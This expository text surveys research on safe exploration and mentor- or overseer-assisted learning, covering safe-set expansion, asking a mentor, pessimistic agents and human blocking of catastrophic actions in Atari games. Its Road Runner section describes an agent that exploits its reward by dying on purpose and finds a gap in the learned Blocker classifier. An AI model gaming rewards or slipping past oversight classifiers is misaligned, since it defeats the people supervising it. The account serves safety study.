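Another approach starts from actions that people already know to be safe and gradually expands from there. Suppose the cooking robot has to run the oven as hot as possible without starting a fire. A fire starts if the smoke level exceeds 10, and the robot's smoke sensor is off by at most 1. The robot knows that 150 degrees is safe, and that the smoke level never rises by more than 1 for every 10 degrees.

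At 150 degrees the sensor reads 2, so the true level is at most 3. That leaves 7 points, and the robot can safely go up to 220 degrees. There the sensor reads 4, so the true level is at most 5, and the robot can go up to 270. At 270 the sensor reads 7, so the robot can go up to 290. The robot has almost doubled the temperature without risking a fire, because it used the measurement at each step to determine how far it could safely go next.

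This procedure needs a safe starting point, a limit on how fast the danger can grow (*smoothness*), and a margin of error for each measurement (*confidence bounds*). If the robot assumed that smoke could rise by 1 point per degree, its first step would be 7 degrees instead of 70. If smoke rose faster than assumed, the robot could start a fire while following the procedure exactly.

Smoothness also explains why the method works for an oven but not for an allergy. The robot can't use what it observes when serving walnut sauce to put a limit on how badly the child might react to peanut sauce.

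SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, used this idea to tune the settings of a system. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, extended it to agents that control a system over many steps. ActSafe learns a statistical model of how its world responds, with a margin of error for each prediction. It keeps a set of policies that it considers safe and adds a new policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

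worst-case cost of π′ + largest possible difference in cost between π and π′ ≤ allowed cost.

The first term falls as the agent learns more about the policies it already considers safe. ActSafe therefore first runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, and seeks reward only once the set of safe policies is large enough. An agent that always sought reward might never gather the information it needs to widen the set. In simulated tasks where rewards were rare, ActSafe did much better than this kind of greedy agent.

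A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that after finitely many episodes the agent's policy is nearly as good as the best one it can safely reach. That policy may be worse than the best safe policy, which the agent may have no safe way to reach. The proof assumes that the agent starts with a known safe policy, that the dynamics are smooth and not too complicated, and that random disturbances have a known form.

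In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum, ActSafe never left the safe region while learning. A version that ignored its own margins of error left it, as did an explorer with no safety rule. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than both, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

The experiments with agents that see through a camera could not follow the theory exactly. A neural network with random initial weights has no useful safe policies, so the agent first spent 200,000 steps collecting data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of all the data, and constraint violations afterwards were much rarer than for the competing methods. But an agent that must learn in the real world from its first step can't have this warm-up unless people provide a place where accidents don't matter.

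### When the safe set cannot grow

The method fails if taking safe actions gives the learner no information about the others. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that must obey an unknown safety constraint in every round. After each action, it finds out how every action would have performed, but it gets a noisy reading of the constraint only for the action it took.

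In the simplest example, the learner's only known safe action is zero, which means doing nothing. The constraint multiplies each component of the action by an unknown number and adds up the results, so doing nothing always gives a reading of zero, whatever the unknown numbers are. The learner therefore learns nothing about any other action, however many rounds it spends doing nothing.

They go on to describe every such dead end by three properties of a set of actions:

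1. Every action in the set is safe.
2. Even perfect knowledge of the constraint inside the set would not prove any action outside it safe.
3. The best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least some amount c.

A learner that starts with such a set and refuses to risk a violation can never leave it. Its regret over T rounds is at least cT, so its average regret per round never falls below c. The abstainer in the hallway is in this position because its only safe option gives it no information about the doors. Here c is 0.7, so its regret over 1,000 steps is 700, as shown in the table.

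Sridharan and Yoo also measure how close a learner is to being trapped. For each round, they take the extra loss from playing a safe action instead of the one the learner preferred, and subtract a multiple of how much the learner can still find out about the constraint from the safe action. If the long-run average of this difference stays above zero whichever safe actions the learner chooses, no algorithm can both stay safe and bring its regret per round down to zero.

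The same problem, still with a linear constraint, has a solution if the learner starts out knowing that every action of size up to b is safe. It can pick the action that looks best and scale it down until it is certainly safe. Because the constraint is linear, an action at one-tenth strength gives one-tenth of the reading, so the learner can still learn from the smaller version. Total regret then grows roughly as the square root of T, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The bound on regret is also proportional to 1/b, so it grows without limit as b approaches zero, and at zero the learner can again only do nothing.

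When there are only finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that for any two candidate constraints, some action known to be safe gives noticeably different readings depending on which one is true. The learner must therefore have a safe way to tell them apart, such as listening at the doors.

The difficulty also mostly disappears if the learner may occasionally violate the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo show that a learner can keep both its regret and its total violations small relative to the number of rounds, without any special relation between safe and unsafe actions. So the impossibility comes from banning all violations, and allowing some doesn't help if a single violation is a catastrophe.

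### How much depends on the starting knowledge

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how far an agent can explore safely before it gets stuck. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps a list of the situations that might follow. Its *feasible zone* contains the pairs of situation and action from which it can stay within the constraints forever, even if the worst listed outcome happens each time.

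The agent finds the largest feasible zone that its current lists allow, then explores that zone fully and deletes from the lists every outcome that its observations have ruled out. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, and a larger zone supplies more observations. The agent repeats these two steps until it reaches an equilibrium, where the zone can't grow and the lists can't get shorter.

Yang and colleagues proved that once the zone is as large as the lists allow, it can grow only if the agent shortens a list *outside* the zone. The agent observes only what happens inside, so it has to assume some continuity between inside and outside. Yang and colleagues assume a known limit L on how much the outcome can change when the situation or the action changes a little. They also assume a world without randomness in which the agent can start from any situation it chooses.

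Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object that moves along a line. The agent controls the object's acceleration and must keep its position and speed within limits. The true value of L was 1.73. The agent started with exact knowledge of what happens in a region close to the resting state. The researchers varied the size of this region and the value of L that the agent assumed.

| Starting knowledge | Share of the largest possible zone reached |
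|---|---|
| Exact within radius 0 | 0.04% |
| Exact within radius 1 | 0.44% |
| Exact within radius 2 | 100% |
| Assumed L of 1.73 | 100% |
| Assumed L of 1.90 | 100% |
| Assumed L of 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Assumed L of 2.50 | 0.84% |

The agent never violated a constraint. When the assumed limit was 10% above the true one, the agent lost nothing in the end, but at 16% above, it was left with about 1% of the zone. A little extra caution can evidently stop learning almost entirely, because a small zone yields too few observations to enlarge it. The exact threshold is specific to this small task, but the same feedback can occur with any method that widens a safe set.

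On a simulated pendulum, the agent stopped at about 52% of the largest zone with the standard settings, and at 10% when its initial lists were longer. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether safe exploration can go no further there or their approximations made the agent stop early.

When L is unknown, they recommend starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until the agent gets a reasonable result, without going below the true value. This is risky for an agent on its own, because it can estimate L from what it sees inside its zone, but the sharpest change may be outside, and the agent would discover that change by crossing it.

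### Staying safe while people judge the answers

Developers often train chat assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers can require the finished model to meet limits on harmful output. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this requirement to every version of the model that produces answers during training, including the slightly altered versions that the method uses to find out which changes would help.

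For each limit, the *margin* is the amount by which the model's average harmlessness exceeds the required level. The method maximises

helpfulness + η × (sum of the logarithms of the margins),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, so the model gets pushed away from the limit, with a force of η divided by the margin. At a margin of 0.5 the force is 2η, and at 0.01 it is 100η. Each round of training has three steps:

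1. People judge whether sample answers are harmless. The method estimates the margins from their verdicts and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The method alters the model slightly in many random directions, and people compare the answers before and after. This shows which changes make the model more helpful or more harmful.
3. The model changes in the best direction, by a step small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

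Chen and colleagues proved that with high probability every version of the model stays within the limits and that training approaches the best policy within them. The proof requires a starting model that already meets every limit with room to spare. It also assumes that small changes to the model have limited effects, that people's verdicts depend on the true quality of answers in a known way, and that when the model is near one or more limits, some change always moves it away from all of them at once.

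The main burden is the number of human judgements required. Halving the model's distance from the best policy multiplies the leading term in the bound by 2⁸, or 256. The theorem's guaranteed margin also shrinks exponentially with the number of limits. At best, it is about 0.08η for one limit and about 0.00001η for three.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and let training adjust only eight parameters. They used other models' scores, with added noise, in place of human judgements. No version of the model broke the harmlessness limit, and its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A competing method that enforces the limit only on average over training reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its successive models were estimated to be over the limit. Those within the limit averaged 2.86. In this test, which was much smaller than any commercial training run, staying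 safe throughout training reduced the improvement in helpfulness by about a third.

The limits are weaker than perfect safety because they apply to a model's average behaviour. A model could satisfy them and still give one disastrous answer among a million harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' learner also isn't really alone, because people judge its answers throughout and have to supply the safe model it starts from. Chen and colleagues suggest using one that has already learned from example answers.

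## A learner that can ask a mentor

The agent in "Heaven or Hell" does badly because it has no safe way to find out which door is good. If someone in the hallway knows, the agent can ask once and earn all 1,000 points without risk. A *mentor* is a person or system that a learner can ask what to do, and whose answer it takes as safe. A learner could ask at every step, but then the mentor would make every decision. The question is whether the learner can stay safe while asking less and less often.

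Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner that can ask a mentor for help can learn without giving up safety. Their result is the best formal case that oversight removes the conflict between safety and learning.

### The chance of surviving the whole run

In their model, a run lasts T steps. At each step the learner sees an *input*, which is a description of its situation, and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor names an action and the learner takes it. Every action has a *payoff* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. Regret is

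mentor's product − learner's product,

with both products taken over the same inputs. A regret of 0.01 means that the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is one percentage point below the mentor's.

Because the payoffs multiply, tiny risks build up, as they do over repeated critical tries. A learner whose payoff is 0.999999 at every step has about a 37% chance of getting through a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also require the learner to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question approaches zero.

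The learner never observes a payoff. People can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. The learner gets all its feedback from the mentor's answers rather than from its own mistakes, so any success in this model contradicts premise 3 of the Upstate Weekly News essay. The learner also doesn't need a definition of catastrophe. It behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, so a single guarantee covers every kind of catastrophe that satisfies the assumptions.

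### Carrying an answer over to a similar case

A learner that rarely sees the same input twice needs a way to apply old answers to new cases. Suppose the cooking robot has to decide whether to serve a fish or throw it away, and only the fish's age matters. A parent has told it to serve a 1-day-old fish, and today's fish is 1.2 days old.

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. Let x be the new input, x′ the old one, and m(x) the action the mentor would choose for x. For some constant L, the assumption is that

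|payoff of m(x) in x − payoff of m(x′) in x| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

If L is 0.05 per day, the robot can serve today's fish without asking, and this raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.01. Unlike the agents that expand a set of safe actions, this learner doesn't need to be given L.

The learner needs some assumption of this kind. If every departure from the mentor's choice were certain to be catastrophic, the learner would have to match the mentor perfectly in cases it had never asked about. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible in general, even when the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

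An allergy seems to violate local generalization, just as it violated the smoothness that widening a safe set requires. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) answers this kind of objection with a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump just above 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart. Likewise, a description that lists allergens would separate walnut sauce from peanut sauce.

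This reply makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, because the learner doesn't need to have the good description itself. The difficulty now is that the learner must measure distances in a way that agrees with that description. A robot that judged sauces by colour and texture would treat the peanut sauce as familiar.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question approaches zero, any learner's worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

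The proof constructs a world in which the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. An adversary divides this range into equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe there. The wrong action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives the learner no information about any other.

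Suppose the run lasts a million steps, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. A learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake lowers the payoff by 1/40,000 on average, and together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The adversary has to choose a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps, and that number grows without limit as runs get longer. With a million sections, each mistake would add so little risk that even a learner that was always wrong would have a better than 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about every one.

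A mentor in this world needs a separate instruction for every section, so its policy is endlessly complicated. The positive result does not apply to such mentors.

### How the learner decides when to ask

Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn in settings where no mistake is catastrophic. A class with finite Littlestone dimension is simple enough, even if an adversary picks every input.

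Alternatively, the class may have a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every combination of yes and no answers. If the family's chilli limit can be any number between 0 and 1, the VC dimension is 1, because no limit makes a dish of heat 0.3 too hot and one of heat 0.6 acceptable. But the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep presenting a dish in the middle of the remaining range. For classes like this one, the theorem requires some randomness in the inputs. The adversary may choose the probabilities but can't concentrate them too heavily on any small region.

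The algorithm combines a standard learner called Hedge with a rule for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a fixed probability p. After an answer, reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. If there was no such question, pick a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and see which action it recommends.
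4. Search the remembered cases for one within a set distance of the present input where the mentor chose that same action. If there is none, ask the mentor and remember the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

The random questions in step 2 keep the number of mistakes low, and step 4 limits the harm each mistake can do. If the chosen policy recommends serving a four-day-old fish, the robot may do so only if a parent has already approved serving a fish of nearly that age. A past instruction to throw away such a fish doesn't count. If the parent would have thrown this one away, local generalization limits the harm from serving it, because the parent approved one that was almost the same.

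With more than two possible actions, the learner runs a separate yes-or-no version for each action.

### What a million steps cost

The bounds depend on the dimension n, which is how many numbers it takes to describe an input. If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)).

With one dimension and a million steps, the learner asks at random 10% of the time, or 100,000 times. It also asks when no suitable remembered case lies within 0.0001 of the input, which adds about 10,000 questions. It makes about 100 mistakes, and if L is 1, each raises the chance of catastrophe by at most about 0.0001, so the total regret is at most about 0.01.

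| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Regret | Steps needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 970,000 | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰² |

These figures are useful for comparison but aren't forecasts, because the regret bound also contains the logarithm of T (about 14 for a million steps) and constants that depend on the problem.

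Regret is lower in longer runs because the learner chooses its settings according to the planned length. Running longer with the same settings wouldn't lower it, since a learner can't undo a risk it has already taken. In one dimension, a learner planning for a billion steps uses a stricter standard of familiarity and has a regret of about 0.001. It asks at about 3% of steps instead of 10%, although the total number of questions rises to about 32 million.

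In ten dimensions, the learner makes only about two mistakes in a million steps. But each mistake could lower its chance of avoiding catastrophe by 27 percentage points, because it has to treat remembered cases up to 0.27 away as similar. A stricter standard would require too many questions, because covering a space takes many more points in higher dimensions. At a spacing of 0.1, a line of length 1 takes ten points, and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion.

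The guarantee therefore has little practical value in a rich environment, such as one seen through a camera or described in ordinary language, if every detail counts as a dimension, because the mentor would have to answer almost every time. But the theorem only gives an upper limit for difficult cases, and a learner might do much better if its inputs vary in only a few ways that matter. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that earlier data could replace many of the questions.

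Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm has to keep a weight for every policy in the list from step 1. For a class with VC dimension 10, that list could contain about 10⁵⁶ policies at the accuracy used in the one-dimensional example.

### When an action changes what comes next

The 2024 result compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs. When actions have lasting effects, this comparison has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it doesn't account for anything the learner's earlier actions have made unreachable. The 2024 model's only goal is also to avoid catastrophe, while people usually want a system to accomplish something too.

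Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions while asking the mentor less and less often. The 2025 paper solves this problem under similar assumptions about the mentor and similarity. It measures regret as the gap between the learner's total reward and what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. If the mentor enters the good room in "Heaven or Hell" and the learner enters the zero room, the learner's regret is almost the whole run's reward.

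The proof has three steps:

1. Take a standard learner that hears the right answer after every prediction, and let it hear the answer only at randomly chosen steps. It makes more mistakes, but still few enough.
2. Make it ask whenever an input is unfamiliar, so that each remaining mistake costs little.
3. Show that any learner with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

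The third step works because the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. We can therefore choose payoffs that make it a catastrophe for the learner to end up somewhere worse than the mentor would have. This choice matters because an agent could avoid other catastrophes by doing nothing useful. If the total chance of ending up somewhere worse is at most R, and the learner loses at most T points when it does, it loses at most about R × T points on average.

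Over T steps in n dimensions, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In one dimension, a learner with a million steps loses about 32,000 points out of a possible million and asks about 32,000 questions. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds grow almost as fast as T when there are many dimensions, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

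With the new settings, the learner in one dimension asks about a third as many questions as in the 2024 version, but its regret for avoiding catastrophe rises from about 0.01 to about 0.03. A mentor can make learning much safer, but the learner still has to accept more risk if it asks fewer questions.

### An adviser who is safe but not especially good

The learner in these results gets close to the mentor's performance, but has no guarantee of exceeding it. An earlier approach can do better. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that can hand over single actions to an adviser. The adviser must meet two conditions:

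- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every situation, the adviser has at least some small chance of taking the best action.

Suppose the family's grandfather never cooks anything dangerous but otherwise picks dinners at random. A robot that always left the cooking to him would be safe, but the dinners would be mediocre. Kosoy's agent instead treats his choices as evidence of which dishes are safe, then finds out for itself which of those the family enjoys.

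The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It regularly picks a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It updates the probabilities after each observation and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

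This agent learns from its own mistakes, but only those it can recover from. It can serve a disappointing stew and learn from the reaction, but it relies on the grandfather to learn about allergens. If he never cooks the family's favourite dish, the agent may never find out that the dish is safe, so he must have some chance of taking the best action.

Kosoy proved bounds for an agent that values later rewards less than earlier ones. If it effectively plans over H steps, the share of reward it loses shrinks as H^(−1/4), and it delegates about H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million steps, those expressions come to 0.03 and 32, but they omit other factors, so the 32 delegations can't be compared directly with the hundreds of thousands of questions above. With 100 hypotheses, the omitted factors multiply the bound on lost reward by more than 1,000, so the bound gives no information at this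 horizon.

The agent also needs a finite number of situations, and the true hypothesis must be among those it considers. Plaut and colleagues avoid both restrictions, but their method needs a known policy class and a reliable measure of similarity instead.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can consider a much wider range of worlds, including infinitely many possibilities and worlds whose rules change over time. The agent ranks these worlds by probability and keeps just enough of the most likely ones for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those worlds.

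Suppose the robot believes there is a 96% chance that peanut sauce would earn a reward of 0.9 and a 4% chance that it would lead to zero reward forever. A familiar stew earns 0.6 in either world. If β is 0.95, the robot considers only the more likely world and serves the sauce. If β is 0.97, it considers both worlds and serves the stew.

A pessimistic agent would explore very little on its own, so this one also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one possible world and one possible description of the mentor's policy according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It then checks whether this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, and whether every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

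Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor approaches zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. This holds even if nobody has described the event in advance or could recognise it at once.

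The argument about the cliff relied on a possible world where jumping leads to endless perfect rewards. The proof reverses this by using a world identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the pessimistic agent can't rule out the bad one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this world and gives any plan that causes the event a worst-case value of zero.

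The required β depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose the agent gives the real world a 1% probability and considers the disastrous copy a thousand times less likely. To limit the risk to 1%, β must be about 99.99999%. If the mentor first controls the agent for long enough to make it nearly certain of the real world, a β of 99.999% is enough.

The agent can still improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives 1 point and one that gives half a point. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

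But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the family has never eaten Thai food, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't serve it unless the mentor chooses it first. This makes the agent less aligned when people would welcome something new. The agent can get better at choosing among things the mentor does, but it depends on the mentor for anything that hasn't been done before.

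The result is also far from a usable method. The agent needs an impractical amount of computation except when its list of worlds is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent might take to reach the mentor's level.

### When nobody can answer

A company may have too many deployed systems to give each one a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step, the learner either *abstains*, which always gives a reward of 0, or *commits* to a previously trained policy. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward has no lower limit.

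The trained policy works well on one typical input, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from that input. Distance therefore measures both how unfamiliar an input is and how bad the outcome could be.

Liaw and Plaut proved that caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough, a learner that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. This includes standard learners that begin by trying every action.

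They also proved that caution may not be enough. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, every input lies at distance 1,000, and the reward can change by up to 1 per unit of distance. Committing might always give 1, or it might give −999. A learner that commits even once may lose 999 points, while one that never commits may miss out on 1,000. Either loss is about as large as the most a whole run could earn.

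The algorithm abstains whenever an input lies outside a trusted region around the typical input. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each box until the results show that committing there is harmful, after which it always abstains in that box. For a run of a million steps, the region has a radius of about 14, so if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single commitment loses at most about 14 points. The learner can make up for that loss over such a long run.

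If the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero, though possibly slowly. With ten dimensions, the main term in the bound on total regret grows as T^(11/12) times a large power of log T. Frequent distant inputs add regret because the learner gives up whatever it could have gained from them.

Without a mentor, the learner again has to learn from its own mistakes, because abstaining gives it no information. This partly supports premise 3, although the mistakes it needs are bounded. The learner also isn't perfectly safe in the ordinary sense. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, no error in their model is irreparable for every run length, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. Outside the model, death and some other losses are permanent.

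### What the mentor has to provide

The guarantees for a learner with a mentor depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor's payoff is 0.999999 per step, even a learner with almost no regret will probably cause a catastrophe within a million steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

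The mentor must also be available whenever the learner asks. Answering 100,000 questions at one per minute would take more than 200 eight-hour days. A tired person might become less careful, but the theorem assumes that the mentor's policy never changes.

In these models, the learner asks the mentor what to do, rather than whether a proposed plan is safe. This is an advantage because a person might not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter point out that we might still trust the same person not to cause that disaster by accident, because the plan is so complicated.

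However, what a mentor does is not always what people want. If a parent always overcooks the vegetables, a robot that matches the parent will overcook them too. It would have zero regret relative to the parent, even though everyone at the table would prefer something else. The definition of alignment in the first section requires more than matching a mentor. Humans can also be wrong about their own interests, which makes it harder to decide when a machine should defer to them.

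Assuming a fixed mentor also leaves out changes in what people want. If the child outgrows the allergy, the robot's remembered answers become outdated. The 2024 algorithm keeps asking some questions at random, but its guarantee doesn't cover a mentor who changes their mind. So the essay's worry about a system locked into an early notion of what people want still applies.

The hardest case is a system that can do things no mentor understands. Yudkowsky's concern about the first critical try is about such systems. They might recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help, but the answer would be useful only if the mentor knew which actions were safe.

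### Whether a learner notices what is unfamiliar

Even an excellent mentor can't help if the learner doesn't ask. Plaut and colleagues use algorithms that perfectly measure the distance from a new case to earlier ones, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent should collect a coin. An agent can learn a substitute goal that leads to the coin during training but not afterwards. The researchers let the agent ask a supervisor for help and compared several rules for when to ask.

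Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state led it to ask only after it had made a mistake. That may be acceptable in a game, but it doesn't protect against a catastrophe.

Further investigation suggested that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. The agent had learned to ignore whatever didn't immediately affect its reward, so a change involving the coin would not have looked unfamiliar to it. A cooking robot could fail the same way if it had trained only in a household without allergies. It would have had no reason to represent allergens, so it might treat dinner for a guest with an allergy as a familiar task.

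## Game agents whose mistakes are blocked or only imagined

Someone who watches everything a learner does can step in even if the learner doesn't ask for help when it should. A parent beside the cooking robot could take the jar of peanut sauce out of its hand and give it a low score for trying. The robot would then get feedback about the disaster without causing it.

Researchers have tested this idea on agents that play video games. In some experiments, a person blocks dangerous actions just before they take effect. In others, the agent only imagines dangerous behaviour, and people judge it before the agent acts.

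### Blocking the action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn to play Atari games without a single catastrophe. Nothing in an Atari game is really beyond repair, so they picked one outcome in each game and treated it as unacceptable from the first moment of training. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person sees it together with the current screen.
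2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends the game a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. The computer records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. The researchers train a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict from these records what the person would block. The Blocker then replaces the person for the rest of training.

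Two of the researchers watched the game themselves for about four and a half hours, slowing it down so that they could react in time. The Blocker then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
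| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | More than 10,000, or 1 per 200 frames | 1 per 10,000 frames |

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues compared them with agents that received the same kind of penalty but could still carry out the catastrophic action. The blocked agents seemed to improve faster and scored much higher. In these games, blocking required human labour but did not reduce performance.

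The Upstate Weekly News essay claimed that learning stops once someone removes the consequences of errors. The Pong agent is a counterexample. It attempted about 120 catastrophes during the hours of human oversight, and none took effect, but the penalty was enough to teach it to attempt them far less often. The rate of attempts fell from about one in 166 frames at first to about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames.

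However, the researchers chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. The overseer of the Pong agent only had to move the paddle up when it got too low, which requires no skill at the game. Losing a point is harder to prevent, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looked wrong. An overseer would need to understand the game very well to block that error. The environment also has to be slow enough for a person to react, which rules out many real tasks.

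### The Pong agent never stopped trying

The Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid the danger, but it still relied on the block. Even after it had mastered the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues switched off further learning, the randomness in the agent's choices, or both, and counted the attempts per 100 games.

| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
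|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent always takes its preferred action | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network forgets earlier learning as it learns other things. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen has few recent experiences of going there, so later training can overwrite what it learned. The trained agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

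In Pong, a human overseer at first blocked every catastrophic move an agent tried to make. Once the overseer stopped, the agent still received penalties for these moves but was free to make them. It did so at a low rate that never seemed to reach zero, even though each penalty was larger than any reward it could get in a whole game. It had to repeat the error from time to time to relearn how bad it was.

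This supports part of the essay's argument, since a learner of this kind does need to keep making errors. But the errors only have to be attempts, which the Blocker stops before they cause a catastrophe. Each attempt brings a new penalty, which reinforces the agent's avoidance of the danger. The drawback is that the Blocker has to stay in place for as long as the agent is learning.

### The Road Runner agent found a gap

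In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. Agents often discover this and die on purpose. The reward therefore favoured dying, which the researchers wanted to prevent.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for the first 16 million frames. Then the agent began dying in a new way, by moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, so the Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

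Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to one death per 10,000 frames. That is one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but an agent that plays for ten million frames would still die about 1,000 times.

The Pong Blocker was much more reliable against an agent trained to cause the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues rewarded one agent for going to the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker still stopped it every time. This is probably because "too close to the bottom" is a simple rule, while there are many ways to die in Road Runner. If a classifier has any gaps, an agent that gets more reward by getting past it has millions of attempts to find one.

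### How many hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned in a similar game to avoid the danger, and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, the overseer would need about 110 days to collect 120 examples. A safer agent takes longer to oversee because it makes the errors the Blocker learns from less often.

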